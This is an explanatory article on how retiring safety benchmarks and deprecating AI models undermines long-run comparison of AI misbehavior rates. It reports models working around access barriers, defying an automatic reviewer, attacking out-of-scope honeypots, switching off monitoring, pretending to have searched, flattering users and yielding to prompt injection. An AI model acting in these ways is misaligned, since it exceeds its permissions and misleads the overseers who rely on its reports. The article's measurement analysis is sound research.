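# Benchmark retirement and model deprecation: can AI misbehavior still be compared over the long run?

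## What is a fixed reference point for AI misbehavior?

Companies that build large AI models routinely retire benchmarks and deprecate models. A benchmark, or test suite, is a set of tasks or scenarios, with a scoring rule, that testers give to many models. Companies tend to replace a benchmark with a harder one after saturation, when nearly all leading models score close to the best possible result. They also withdraw the models themselves. They first announce that a model will be withdrawn, which is called deprecation. Requests to the model fail from its retirement date, which is often only a year or two after release.

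Retiring benchmarks and deprecating models are both understandable, since a test that every model passes teaches little and old models cost money to keep running. But these practices make it harder to tell whether current models deceive users, cheat on tasks or bypass restrictions more or less often than the models of three years ago did. Answering that question requires a measurement of the old models that can be compared with a measurement of the new ones. Whether one exists depends on what goes into the measurement.

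### What goes into a misbehavior rate

The basic quantity is the misbehavior rate, the share of test cases in which a model does something that its developer or the test's designers count as wrong. A model that lies to the user in 12 of 200 test conversations has a rate of 6% on that test. Some developers instead report the share of safe responses, so that higher is better. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail proportions like these.

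Developers publish these rates in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. The model name on a system card may not identify an exact version. Testers run a snapshot, which is one fixed, dated version of a model, but customers may request an alias, a name that the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, lists `gpt-5.6` as an alias that sends requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`. Two people who test the same alias six months apart may therefore be testing different snapshots.

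The reference point also includes the measuring apparatus. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses typical vocabulary for it. A task is a single test case, and each attempt at it is a trial. Testers run several trials per task because a model's output varies from one run to the next. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another AI model, decides whether a response passes or, in a test of misbehavior, whether it counts as misbehavior. The harness is the software that runs the test, including the prompts, the tools the model can use and the sampling settings, which control how random its output is. According to the guide, a test of an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools over many steps, always tests the harness and the model together.

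A grader applies someone's idea of right and wrong, and that idea can be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and got the user a better result than the test's designers had planned for. The test's rules counted this as a failure. A more generous grader would have passed it, and a stricter one might have flagged the use of the loophole as misbehavior.

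The harness can greatly affect how often a model is found to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of four of the company's models on simulated office work, which counted unwanted outcomes such as unauthorized purchases and leaked data. OpenAI ran the test with and without a written policy in the prompt about when to ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 18.8% without the policy and 8.0% with it. The rate for a sister model, GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 19.7% to 7.2%, which reversed the order of the two models, although gaps that small may be chance. Anyone who compared 18.8% from one year with 8.0% from the next, without knowing about the prompt, would see a large improvement in a model that had not changed.

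Editing a test raises the same problem. One test in the Astra card measures how often a model tries to run a command anyway after an automatic reviewer has refused to allow it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs. Later the same month, OpenAI ran a "slightly updated" version of the test, and the rate was 7.3%. Some of that difference may be due to sampling noise rather than the edit.

A misbehavior rate r(M, T, A) depends on at least the model M, the test T and the apparatus A. A difference between two rates is evidence about the models only if T and A were the same both times, or if somebody knows by other means how much they contributed. OpenAI similarly warns that readers should generally not treat scores from earlier system cards as directly comparable with the latest ones, because policies, graders, datasets and other details change.

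GPT-5.6 Sol has no single misbehavior rate, and its results in that one card show how much T alone can change the measured rate. The model worked around a warning or an access barrier in 64% of runs on one test and defied the automatic reviewer in 5% on another. It caused unwanted outcomes in 18.8% of the office tasks. When OpenAI replayed some 54,000 real coding tasks from its own staff, its monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 0.135% of them.

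### Two models and two tests

Suppose a developer has an old and a new model and an old and a new test, and uses the same grader and harness throughout. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Misbehavior rate (invented numbers) | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | unknown |
| New model | 10% | 35% |

The figures most likely to reach the public are the ones on the diagonal, where each model takes the test that was current when it came out. Read on their own, 40% and then 35% look like a slight improvement. But let *u* stand for the unknown rate of the old model on the new test. Then

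35 − 40 = (35 − *u*) + (*u* − 40)

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model while the new test stays fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the test while the old model stays fixed. Since *u* cancels, the 5-point drop is compatible with any value of *u*. If *u* is 70%, the new model misbehaves half as often as the old one on the new test. If *u* is 35%, the two models misbehave equally often on that test, and if it is 20%, the new model misbehaves much more often.

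The new model's 10% on the old test avoids this problem. We can use that score to split the headline change of −5 points into (35 − 10) + (10 − 40), or 25 − 30. The new model does 30 points better than its predecessor on the old test, but the new test is 25 points harsher on the new model than the old test was. The headline drop is small because a large improvement and a large increase in difficulty nearly cancel out.

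If the developer drops the old test before running the new model on it, the 10% is never measured. If it retires the old model before the new test is ready, nobody outside the company can find out *u*. If it does both, only the 40% and the 35% remain, and nobody can tell from those two numbers whether the models changed.

Retiring a test or a model prevents new measurements, but rates that were measured and published while both were available remain on record. A retired test is usually easier to bring back than a retired closed model. Anyone who kept the test's files, grader and harness can run it again, but usually only the company has a copy of its closed model.

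Either of the off-diagonal cells restores some comparison. The 10% lets the developer compare the models on the old test's cases, and *u* lets it compare them on the new test's cases. The two comparisons can disagree. If *u* were 20%, the new model would be much better than its predecessor on the old test and clearly worse on the new one. This is plausible because developers train against failures they already know about, while people who write new tests look for others.

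Simple scaling is also an unsafe way to estimate one cell from the other. The new model misbehaves 3.5 times as often on the new test as on the old one, and applying the same factor to the old model's 40% gives an impossible 140%. Better statistical methods exist for estimating a missing cell, but each relies on its own assumptions.

Even when a model has a score on a test, that score needs careful interpretation. Test designers often choose cases that existing models fail, which almost guarantees that those models score badly. The Astra card's fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful help, is an extreme example. OpenAI generated them with attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models. On the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 97.3%. OpenAI notes that prompts chosen this way should be expected to produce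 low scores for the earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training, so the new model's robustness is probably real, but the size of the gap partly reflects which models the attackers targeted.

Developers sometimes run both the old and new tests on both the old and new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results for the new models and their predecessors on an older "Standard" set of requests for forbidden content and a newer, harder set called Production Benchmarks. OpenAI's recent models were close to perfect on the Standard set, so there was little left to compare. On the harder set, one of the new models, gpt-5-main, did better than its predecessor GPT-4o in some categories and worse in others, with two of the declines statistically significant. OpenAI also announced in the card that it planned to stop publishing the older set.

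### Three meanings of "absolute"

People who ask whether misbehavior has risen or fallen "in absolute terms" may mean the rate on a fixed test, the rate in real use, or the level of danger.

A misbehavior rate on a fixed test is the share of the test's cases in which the model misbehaved, and it describes only those cases. Yu and colleagues recommend calling it an "observed frequency" or "sample proportion" rather than a "probability", because the test's designers chose the cases and could have chosen others. OpenAI similarly cautions that error rates on its Production Benchmarks do not represent average traffic.

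A rate in real use is the share of ordinary conversations or tasks in which the model misbehaves, and it is usually far smaller. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, counts such cases per 100,000 turns of conversation. One example is "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. This appeared about 35 times per 100,000 turns among users of GPT-5.4.

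A model's failure rate on a test can differ from its failure rate in real use because the test's designers choose how much each case counts, while users ask for some things far more often than others. Yu and colleagues suggest a rough correction, which multiplies the model's failure rate in a category by that category's share of real queries. Claude 3 Haiku's uncorrected failure rate is 2.2% on self-harm requests and 4.9% on hateful or toxic ones, a ratio of about two. After the correction, the rates are roughly 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hateful or toxic requests.

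A change in a model's test results does not always go in the same direction as the change in real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI checked this for successive GPT-5 models, using 13 cases in which the real-use rate of some kind of forbidden content had shifted by a factor of 1.5 or more from one model to the next. Results on the challenging prompts in OpenAI's system cards got the direction right in 7 cases, about as often as guessing would. The team's own method got it right in 12. It takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, has the new model write the next reply and grades that reply. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the team was evaluating its own method, but 7 out of 13 is a poor result for the kind of test on which most public comparisons rest. Test and real-use results did move in the same direction for sycophancy, or flattering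 and over-agreeable answers. OpenAI found that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell by 64% between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main. In early trials on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

Real-use rates are also an imperfect reference point because they change as users bring new kinds of work and connect new tools. Williams and colleagues found that in the typical category, the rate varied more within a single model's lifetime than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' standing instructions during that time make the comparison less clear.

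Safety engineers define risk by both the likelihood of a harmful event and its severity, so a rate alone does not measure danger. Most AI tests leave severity out. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. A high rate can consist of minor misbehavior. The 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a test that, by OpenAI's description, mostly covers low-stakes situations. After one of the two significant declines in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI's reviewers read the offending outputs and judged them to be of low severity. The 0.135%, by contrast, counts actions at level 3 or above on a scale from 0 to 4, such as deleting someone's cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. GPT-6 Astra's figure on the same tasks was 0.063%, or 34 cases compared with its predecessor's 73. That is roughly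 half, but if people give the newer model ten times as many tasks, the number of such incidents still rises about fivefold. The worst events may also be too rare to appear in any sample. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not turn up in a simulation of 1 million.

A frozen test suite keeps its items, grader and harness unchanged so that somebody can rerun it later. It can supply only the first of these quantities, the rate on a fixed test. Its cases stay the same while people's uses of AI change, and it doesn't measure how many people rely on a model or what the model has access to. It does allow a comparison in which only the model differs.

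### Shifting baselines

Without such comparisons, people fall back on their sense of what is normal, which can shift between generations. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists measures losses from the fish stocks it met at the start of its career, so the next generation accepts the depleted stocks as normal. Later research suggests that the pattern is common well beyond fishing. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive their environment. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction. Faulty memory could explain some of this, and most of the studies didn't supply the historical records needed to rule it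 out, but Soga and Gaston doubt that it had a large effect, since nearly all the places in question really had deteriorated. Where nobody can restore the earlier state for people to see, they regard accurate information about the past as "virtually the only viable option" for correcting a baseline. In AI, a generation of models lasts a year or two, so a researcher who enters the field in 2026 may never have used a model from 2023. If that model is no longer available and nobody runs the tests of its day, a colleague who remembers it as more deceitful, or less, has no way to check, and the percentages in its system card refer to a test that no current model has taken. Soga and Gaston note that baselines can in principle also shift upward when conditions improve, and missing records would hide a fall in misbehavior just as well as a rise.

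## Why are tests of misbehavior replaced?

AI developers drop tests of misbehavior for several reasons. In recent system cards, they often cite saturation, but they use the word loosely. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives a measurable definition, under which a benchmark is saturated when its best-scoring models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the models score about the same but well below that level, the benchmark is only stagnant, because better models may spread the scores out again.

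### Measuring saturation

The index that Akhtar and colleagues propose compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the uncertainty in their scores. Write s₁ and s₅ for the two scores, as fractions, and n for the number of test items. Then

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the gap, and R is the gap divided by SE. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with SE, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

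The formula also applies to tests of misbehavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives results for five models on 300 harmful requests about elections. Four models gave no harmful responses, scoring 100%, and the fifth gave one, scoring 99.67%. The standard error is about 0.014, the gap between the two scores is about a quarter of that, and S is 0.94.

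The formula uses √n where an ordinary standard error would have n. Akhtar and colleagues made this change because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. The change treats 300 items as if there were only 17. With the ordinary formula, the election test gets an S of only 0.37, which is moderate. When the team tried the ordinary formula on all its benchmarks, their ranking changed little (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five bands. The ranking therefore depends less on the choice of formula than any count of saturated benchmarks does. S also measures only how tightly scores bunch together, not how close they are to the top, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

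Akhtar and colleagues count 29 of 60 benchmarks, with 14 of those in the very high band. They started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports on new models by large developers, and added some widely cited ones. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring and reasonably current leaderboards, then added more of the types that were scarce. Twenty-three researchers annotated the benchmarks, and the analysis covers 14 properties, such as age, size and whether the items are public.

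Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those from the past two years. The second figure is arguably more important, because it means that many benchmarks saturate within two years. The trend with age is not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included the other properties. The other was size, with larger tests less saturated, though the formula partly guarantees this because it includes test size, n.

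Keeping test items private made no detectable difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, and a comparison of 4 with 56 could detect only a very large effect. Akhtar and colleagues reasonably conclude that designers shouldn't rely on private items alone. Benchmarks curated by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age. This finding is also tentative, because the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were older on average and the team could not fully separate the effects of age and curation.

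These are mainly capability benchmarks, covering areas such as knowledge, reasoning and coding, so their results apply only in part to misbehavior tests. Bunched scores pose the same statistical problem for both kinds of test. Age probably matters for both too, since developers have longer to train against the failures that an old test exposes. But capability tests can leave more room for improvement. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, recommends moving on to tasks such as open mathematical problems and making programs run faster, where models can keep improving past the best human result. A misbehavior rate can't fall below zero, and a misbehavior test can be made harder only by making the situation more tempting or the attacker more skilful, so the harder test measures behavior in a different situation.

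### Rates close to zero

Suppose a model passes all 300 cases in a test. If its true failure rate on such cases is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The result makes higher rates implausible but doesn't rule out any lower rate. For n cases with no failures, the bound is approximately 3/n.

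Suppose an old model's true failure rate is 0.5% and its successor's is 0.05%. On a test of 300 cases, the old model has a 22% chance of having no failures and the new one has an 86% chance. Even if the new model has no failures, the old one needs at least six for the difference to be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, 5% level). A model with a true rate of 0.5% fails six or more times in fewer than 1 in 200 runs of the whole test, so the test would almost never detect this tenfold improvement.

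The table shows roughly how many cases testers must run on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a given fall at the same 5% significance level.

| True rate, old model | True rate, new model | Cases needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 80 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 9,400 |
| 0.5% | 0.05% | 2,200 |
| 0.05% | 0.005% | 22,000 |

Detecting that a failure rate has halved takes more than a hundred times as many test cases when the rate starts at 0.5% as when it starts at 40%. A test that models often fail therefore yields far more information per case, which is a strong practical reason to write harder tests.

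Real comparisons have the same limits. OpenAI replayed 50,319 coding tasks from its own staff with a newer model, GPT-6 Sol. The newer model was flagged for serious misbehavior 42 times, compared with 66 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is a little over two standard errors, so fifty thousand tasks were barely enough to establish a fall of about a third. In a test of attacks on models that operate a computer, Anthropic counted two successes in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five against Claude Opus 5, and judged the difference indistinguishable from noise.

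Running each case several times solves part of the problem fairly cheaply. Eight runs of each of the 300 cases would usually reveal the fall from 0.5% to 0.05% on those cases. A test that looks saturated after one run of each case may therefore still distinguish the models after eight, although eight runs are expensive when each case is a long task for an agent.

Grader errors limit how much repeating a test can help. If a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent responses, the two measured rates become about 1.0% and 0.55%, and the number of cases needed rises from 2,200 to about 6,000. Graders do flag borderline responses. Anthropic says the grading of its main set of harmful requests is deliberately conservative, and that many of the flagged responses about illegal drugs actively discouraged their use. Repeating a test also doesn't show how a model behaves in situations the test leaves out.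 In one test, GPT-6 Astra never attacked a planted target, but OpenAI warns that this result doesn't establish that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere.

### Tests that go out of date

A test can also lose its value while models still fail it. If its items leak into training data, a model may score well because it memorized them. OpenAI suspected this had happened with ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, so it built an internal version from recently disclosed vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on the original and at most 5.5% on the new version. ExploitBench tests capability rather than misbehavior, and the two versions may also differ in difficulty, but a gap that large gives a developer good reason to distrust the original score.

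Faulty items are common. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and leaked items. In SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, some checks rejected correct programs. A similar fault in a misbehavior test counts proper behavior as misbehavior, so the measured rate stays above zero however well the model behaves. Removing such items is right, but it changes the test.

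New products create situations that older tests never covered. For example, the automatic reviewer described earlier is a feature of OpenAI's coding product Codex. A test of whether models defy this reviewer makes sense only for models that act through tools, so there is no obvious way to give the test to a chatbot from 2022 that could only write text.

Tests are also replaced when new threats appear. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and planted a second target in the software around each one. A model that attacks this second target, a honeypot, is cheating because the target is outside its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI needed a new test because its old ones weren't designed for this kind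 of incident, but the new test's results only go back to 2026.

Developers also change their minds about what counts as harm. In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic split its tests on self-harm and eating disorders in two, merged two child-safety tests to match a revised internal policy, and added a category for illegal drugs. It also replaced the grader for long conversations about suicide and self-harm with two separate ones, meant to catch problems that reviewers had noticed in an earlier model, such as referring a user to a crisis service too late.

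On those conversations, Mythos Preview responded appropriately 94% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 76% and Claude Opus 4.6 64%. In the September card, Anthropic's scores for five newer models, tested without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), ranged from 54% to 69%. The newer models may respond much worse than Mythos Preview, or Anthropic may have changed the grader, the simulated users or the setup again. Readers can't tell which from the published scores, because the two sets of results have no model in common.

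Tests from outside the companies are more likely to be neglected than formally replaced. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks and classed the code repositories of 137 as stale. A long-run comparison needs a test that nobody edits, so staleness isn't always bad, but someone still has to keep the code working as the software around it changes. Solanke also found that benchmarks often use the same name for a measure but define it differently. For example, some count every successful jailbreak in the "attack success rate", while others count each strategy once or grade the severity of the result. A replacement can therefore use the same name for a measure as the old test while counting something else.

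### What developers ran at the changeover

Replacing a test disrupts long-run comparison least when the developer runs the old and new tests on the same models at least once. OpenAI did this in the GPT-5 system card for its largest replacement, the move from the Standard set to the harder Production Benchmarks. In its cards for GPT-5.5 and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported the Production Benchmarks and explained that the Standard tests had become relatively saturated. The published results therefore overlap at the GPT-5 generation. If a later model became worse at handling the easier requests, these cards would not show it.

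The Production Benchmarks have grown since then. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new sets, including one on emotional reliance, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI ran its tests on both the August and the October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model, so the new sets began with results from an earlier model for comparison, though that model was only about seven weeks older.

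OpenAI has also dropped two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent will read. It said that recent models had saturated both tests, but gave no final scores on them when discussing the change for GPT-6 Astra. Scores on the replacements, which use an automated attacker, are already close to the maximum. Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. It also resisted 99.99% of direct attempts by users to override its instructions, and OpenAI calls that test saturated too.

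In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic said that one of its honesty tests had saturated. In this test, a model gets two questions about something that doesn't exist, such as an invented theory. The first is whether the theory is real, and the second is how people typically apply it, as if it were real. A model counts as dishonest if it rejects the theory when answering the first question but plays along with the second. Anthropic replaced the version it had used for Claude Opus 4.6 with a much harder one and warned that the results are "not directly comparable to prior figures". It compared several models on the new version but printed no old scores beside them, so readers can rank the models of April 2026 but can't tell how much harder the new test is.

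Anthropic kept another honesty test, MASK, which measures whether a model under pressure will state something it believes to be false. In April, three of the five models had the same high score on it and the other two scored slightly lower, which could have been a reason to retire it too. MASK was still in use in September, when Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. A test on which models already score near the maximum can't show much further improvement, but it can still show that a model has become worse.

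The clearest case of a changed definition is Anthropic's replacement of its influence-operations suite in September 2026. In these tests, a simulated user tries over a long conversation to get help with covert propaganda, such as running networks of fake accounts. The new suite has 16 scenarios, with 10 conversations generated from each. It includes less obvious requests that look like ordinary work, such as debugging code or sorting posts. The grading also changed, so that partial help towards a harmful outcome now counts as harmful even if the model never completes the request.

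Anthropic says the new scenarios cover everything the retired suite did, but its account of the change includes no scores from the old suite. Without those scores, outsiders cannot separate the effect of the new scenarios from the effect of the stricter grading. In one conversation, Mythos 5.1 helped write legitimate messages for a social-media campaign but declined to produce the posting schedule and backdated account histories that would have disguised who was behind it. A grader's verdict on such a case can depend entirely on how it treats partial help. Anthropic could separate the two effects by applying the new grading rules to saved conversations from the old suite, without running the models again.

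A related Anthropic test shows how quickly a new test can become saturated. It measures whether a model can run an online influence campaign from start to finish, using a variant of the model with much of its safety training removed. Anthropic created the test for the April card and later revised it. By September, Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on its two scenarios, and the company judged that the test appeared saturated and began work on a successor. It meant that the top model's scores were too close to the maximum to show whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. The other three models scored between 18.5 and 26, so the test still separated models quite well. A developer checking for a danger threshold may therefore retire a test that is still good for comparing models.

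### The case for replacement

A test that every model passes can give false comfort, especially if the test was poor to begin with. In slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) single out saturation on a benchmark with known flaws as the worst case, because it suggests that a question about a model has an answer when it doesn't. If a test is sound and covers what it should, though, near-perfect scores may mean that models have stopped doing what it measures. The scores look the same either way, and often only a new test can show which explanation is right.

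In the drug category that Anthropic added in April, Mythos Preview responded inappropriately to more than 25% of requests, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. On a separate set of supposedly harder requests, which had no drug category, the two models scored almost the same, at 99.14% and 99.19%. If Anthropic had relied on that set alone, it would have missed a serious regression.

Attacks on coding agents provide even stronger evidence. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, trains an automated attacker to plant malicious instructions in 40 coding scenarios and gives it 200 attempts at each. In 2026 it replaced this attacker with a stronger one. Anthropic published results for both attackers on the same models and scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with the models' extended reasoning on and without Anthropic's extra filters against such attacks.

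| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

On the earlier test, Sonnet 5 looked almost immune and Opus 5 looked much safer than either version of Fable. The stronger attacker broke through Sonnet 5's defenses at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, and Opus 5 went from second best to worst. A safety filter routed many of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack on Fable 5.1 went through that model. The attacker also trained on the same scenarios it was tested on, which real attackers can't do, so the absolute rates probably overstate the danger. Even so, the earlier results alone would have given a badly mistaken idea of how these models hold up against a better attacker. Anthropic warns that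 fixed collections of known attacks can create a false sense of security for this reason.

The usual advice for keeping a test informative can also conflict with long-run comparison. Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing items periodically, rotating hidden subsets and collecting new adversarial examples. These changes help a test separate the latest models, but they make this year's score harder to compare with last year's unless some of the old material stays in. They also recommend deciding in advance when and how to revise or retire a benchmark. This is more compatible with a long record, because a retirement plan can include one last round in which the same models take both the old test and the new one. Anthropic and Gray Swan have published such a round for the two attackers, and Anthropic says it will use the stronger one as its main coding test from now on.

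## How long do AI models stay available after release?

A model can be tested on both an old benchmark and its replacement only if it is still available when the replacement is ready. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models (the numbers a model learns in training) on their own or their partners' machines, so they decide when outsiders lose access. Among ten well-known models from these companies, the median time from release to retirement is 13.4 months.

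### From release to retirement

*Model deprecations* sorts Anthropic's models into four stages: active, legacy, deprecated and retired. Anthropic fully supports active models and no longer updates legacy ones. Deprecated models still work, but Anthropic has named a replacement and a retirement date for each. OpenAI has three stages and calls the last one "shutdown".

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It has given 60 to 62 days' notice for every retirement date announced since December 2025. Before that, it gave users of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 about six months.

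In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and at least three months' notice for specialized variants, such as those tuned for chat or coding. Preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI can also move faster for safety or compliance reasons. It gave six months' notice for the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. But on October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, only three months later. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice in its list of deprecations.

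Google's notice periods have varied more. According to Google's changelog, developers had 103 days' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11 for the preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Google also now retires some models by sending their requests to a different model, so they still succeed. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and has rerouted requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash since October 8. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, lists the same plan for Gemini 4 Argon from December 15, nine weeks after Google released it as its most capable model.

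New users often lose access before existing ones. Microsoft, which rents out OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, schedules a model's retirement for 18 months after launch but closes it to new customers after 12. On September 18, 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, but said the models were not deprecated. It deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro about six weeks later and began rerouting requests for it on December 1. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, developers objected that the restriction contradicted the published shutdown date. These restrictions particularly hinder replication, because a team trying to repeat someone else's experiment may never have used the model before.

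### Ten lifespans

The table gives the time from release to retirement for ten models with published end dates, in months of 30.44 days. The models come from three companies and span several generations, and they include both previews and full releases.

| Model | Released | Retired | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | November 18, 2025 | March 9, 2026 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | February 27, 2025 | July 14, 2025 | 4.5 |
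| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 002) | September 24, 2024 | September 24, 2025 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 12.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 5, 2025 | June 1, 2026 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 (scheduled) | 16.1 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 (scheduled) | 19.8 |
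| GPT-4 (June 2023 snapshot) | June 13, 2023 | October 23, 2026 | 40.3 |

The retirement dates come from the companies' own lists. For Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the list is from Google Cloud, Google's service for business customers. The release date for Opus 4 is the date of the AWS News Blog post *Introducing Claude 4 in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). For o3, GPT-5 and the other Claude models, the release date is the one in the snapshot's name, which can be slightly too early. The date in the Opus 4 snapshot's name, for instance, is eight days before the launch.

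Without the two previews, the median rises to 14.9 months. It is similar in a less selective sample, Anthropic's eleven retired Claude models with a date in their names. Those models lasted 12 to 25 months from that date, with a median of 14.

OpenAI's main models used to stay available longer. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 was available for 40 months, the first snapshot of GPT-4o for 29 and o1 for 22, while GPT-5 will have been available for 16. Part of this decline arises because OpenAI shut down GPT-4, the first GPT-4o and o1 on the same day, so the older models had necessarily lasted longer. But GPT-5.1, which OpenAI plans to shut down on April 1, 2027, will also have been available for less than 17 months.

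A new test can be run only on models that are still available, so the age of the oldest one limits how far back the results can go. In early December 2026, the oldest Claude model on Anthropic's own service is Haiku 4.5, which is about 14 months old. OpenAI still offers GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, but will shut it down on January 14, 2027, along with the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Judging by a list of surviving models that a developer posted in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the oldest general-purpose text model left will then be GPT-5.1, from November 2025. The shutdown will shorten the period that a new test of OpenAI's models can cover from 30 months to 14.

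### Why providers retire models

Anthropic gives the most direct reason for retiring models, which is to make sure it has capacity for new ones. A large model runs on many specialized chips, which have to hold its weights in memory whether it gets a million requests an hour or ten. A provider that serves twenty models needs twenty such groups of chips, each with spare capacity for busy periods. Anthropic has said that the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. As customers move to newer models, an old one brings in less money, but the minimum cost of keeping it available stays the same. Google also cited capacity when it restricted Gemini 2.5.

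OpenAI gives other reasons. It said the large round of shutdowns it announced in April 2026 would improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose the right model. In an earlier round, it also cited declining usage. Some developers in *Deprecation notice* were unconvinced, especially those who had spent a lot of time adapting the old models to their needs. Their doubts about ease of choice are reasonable, since OpenAI could have listed the old models separately and kept them running. Declining usage is a better reason, because it means the company is reserving chips for very few customers.

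Safety is a third reason for retiring models. OpenAI says in the introduction to its list that it retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, and Anthropic uses almost the same words. People can exploit an old model's weaker defenses against misuse for as long as they can send it requests. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model at short notice if it finds a security or compliance problem. But in their lists, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attributes the retirement of any model in the table to a specific safety problem, and Anthropic also counts safety risks among the downsides of retiring models. Capacity and cost therefore probably explain most of the retirement dates.

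### Chat products, developer access and weights

A company can remove a model from its chat product, close the API that developers and researchers use to send it requests, or delete the weights. These steps often happen at very different times, if they happen at all.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with a short extension for some business customers, but kept it in the API (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). The last snapshots will stay in the API for eleven months after that date. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, four months after its release, but the model should remain in the API for more than a year after its removal.

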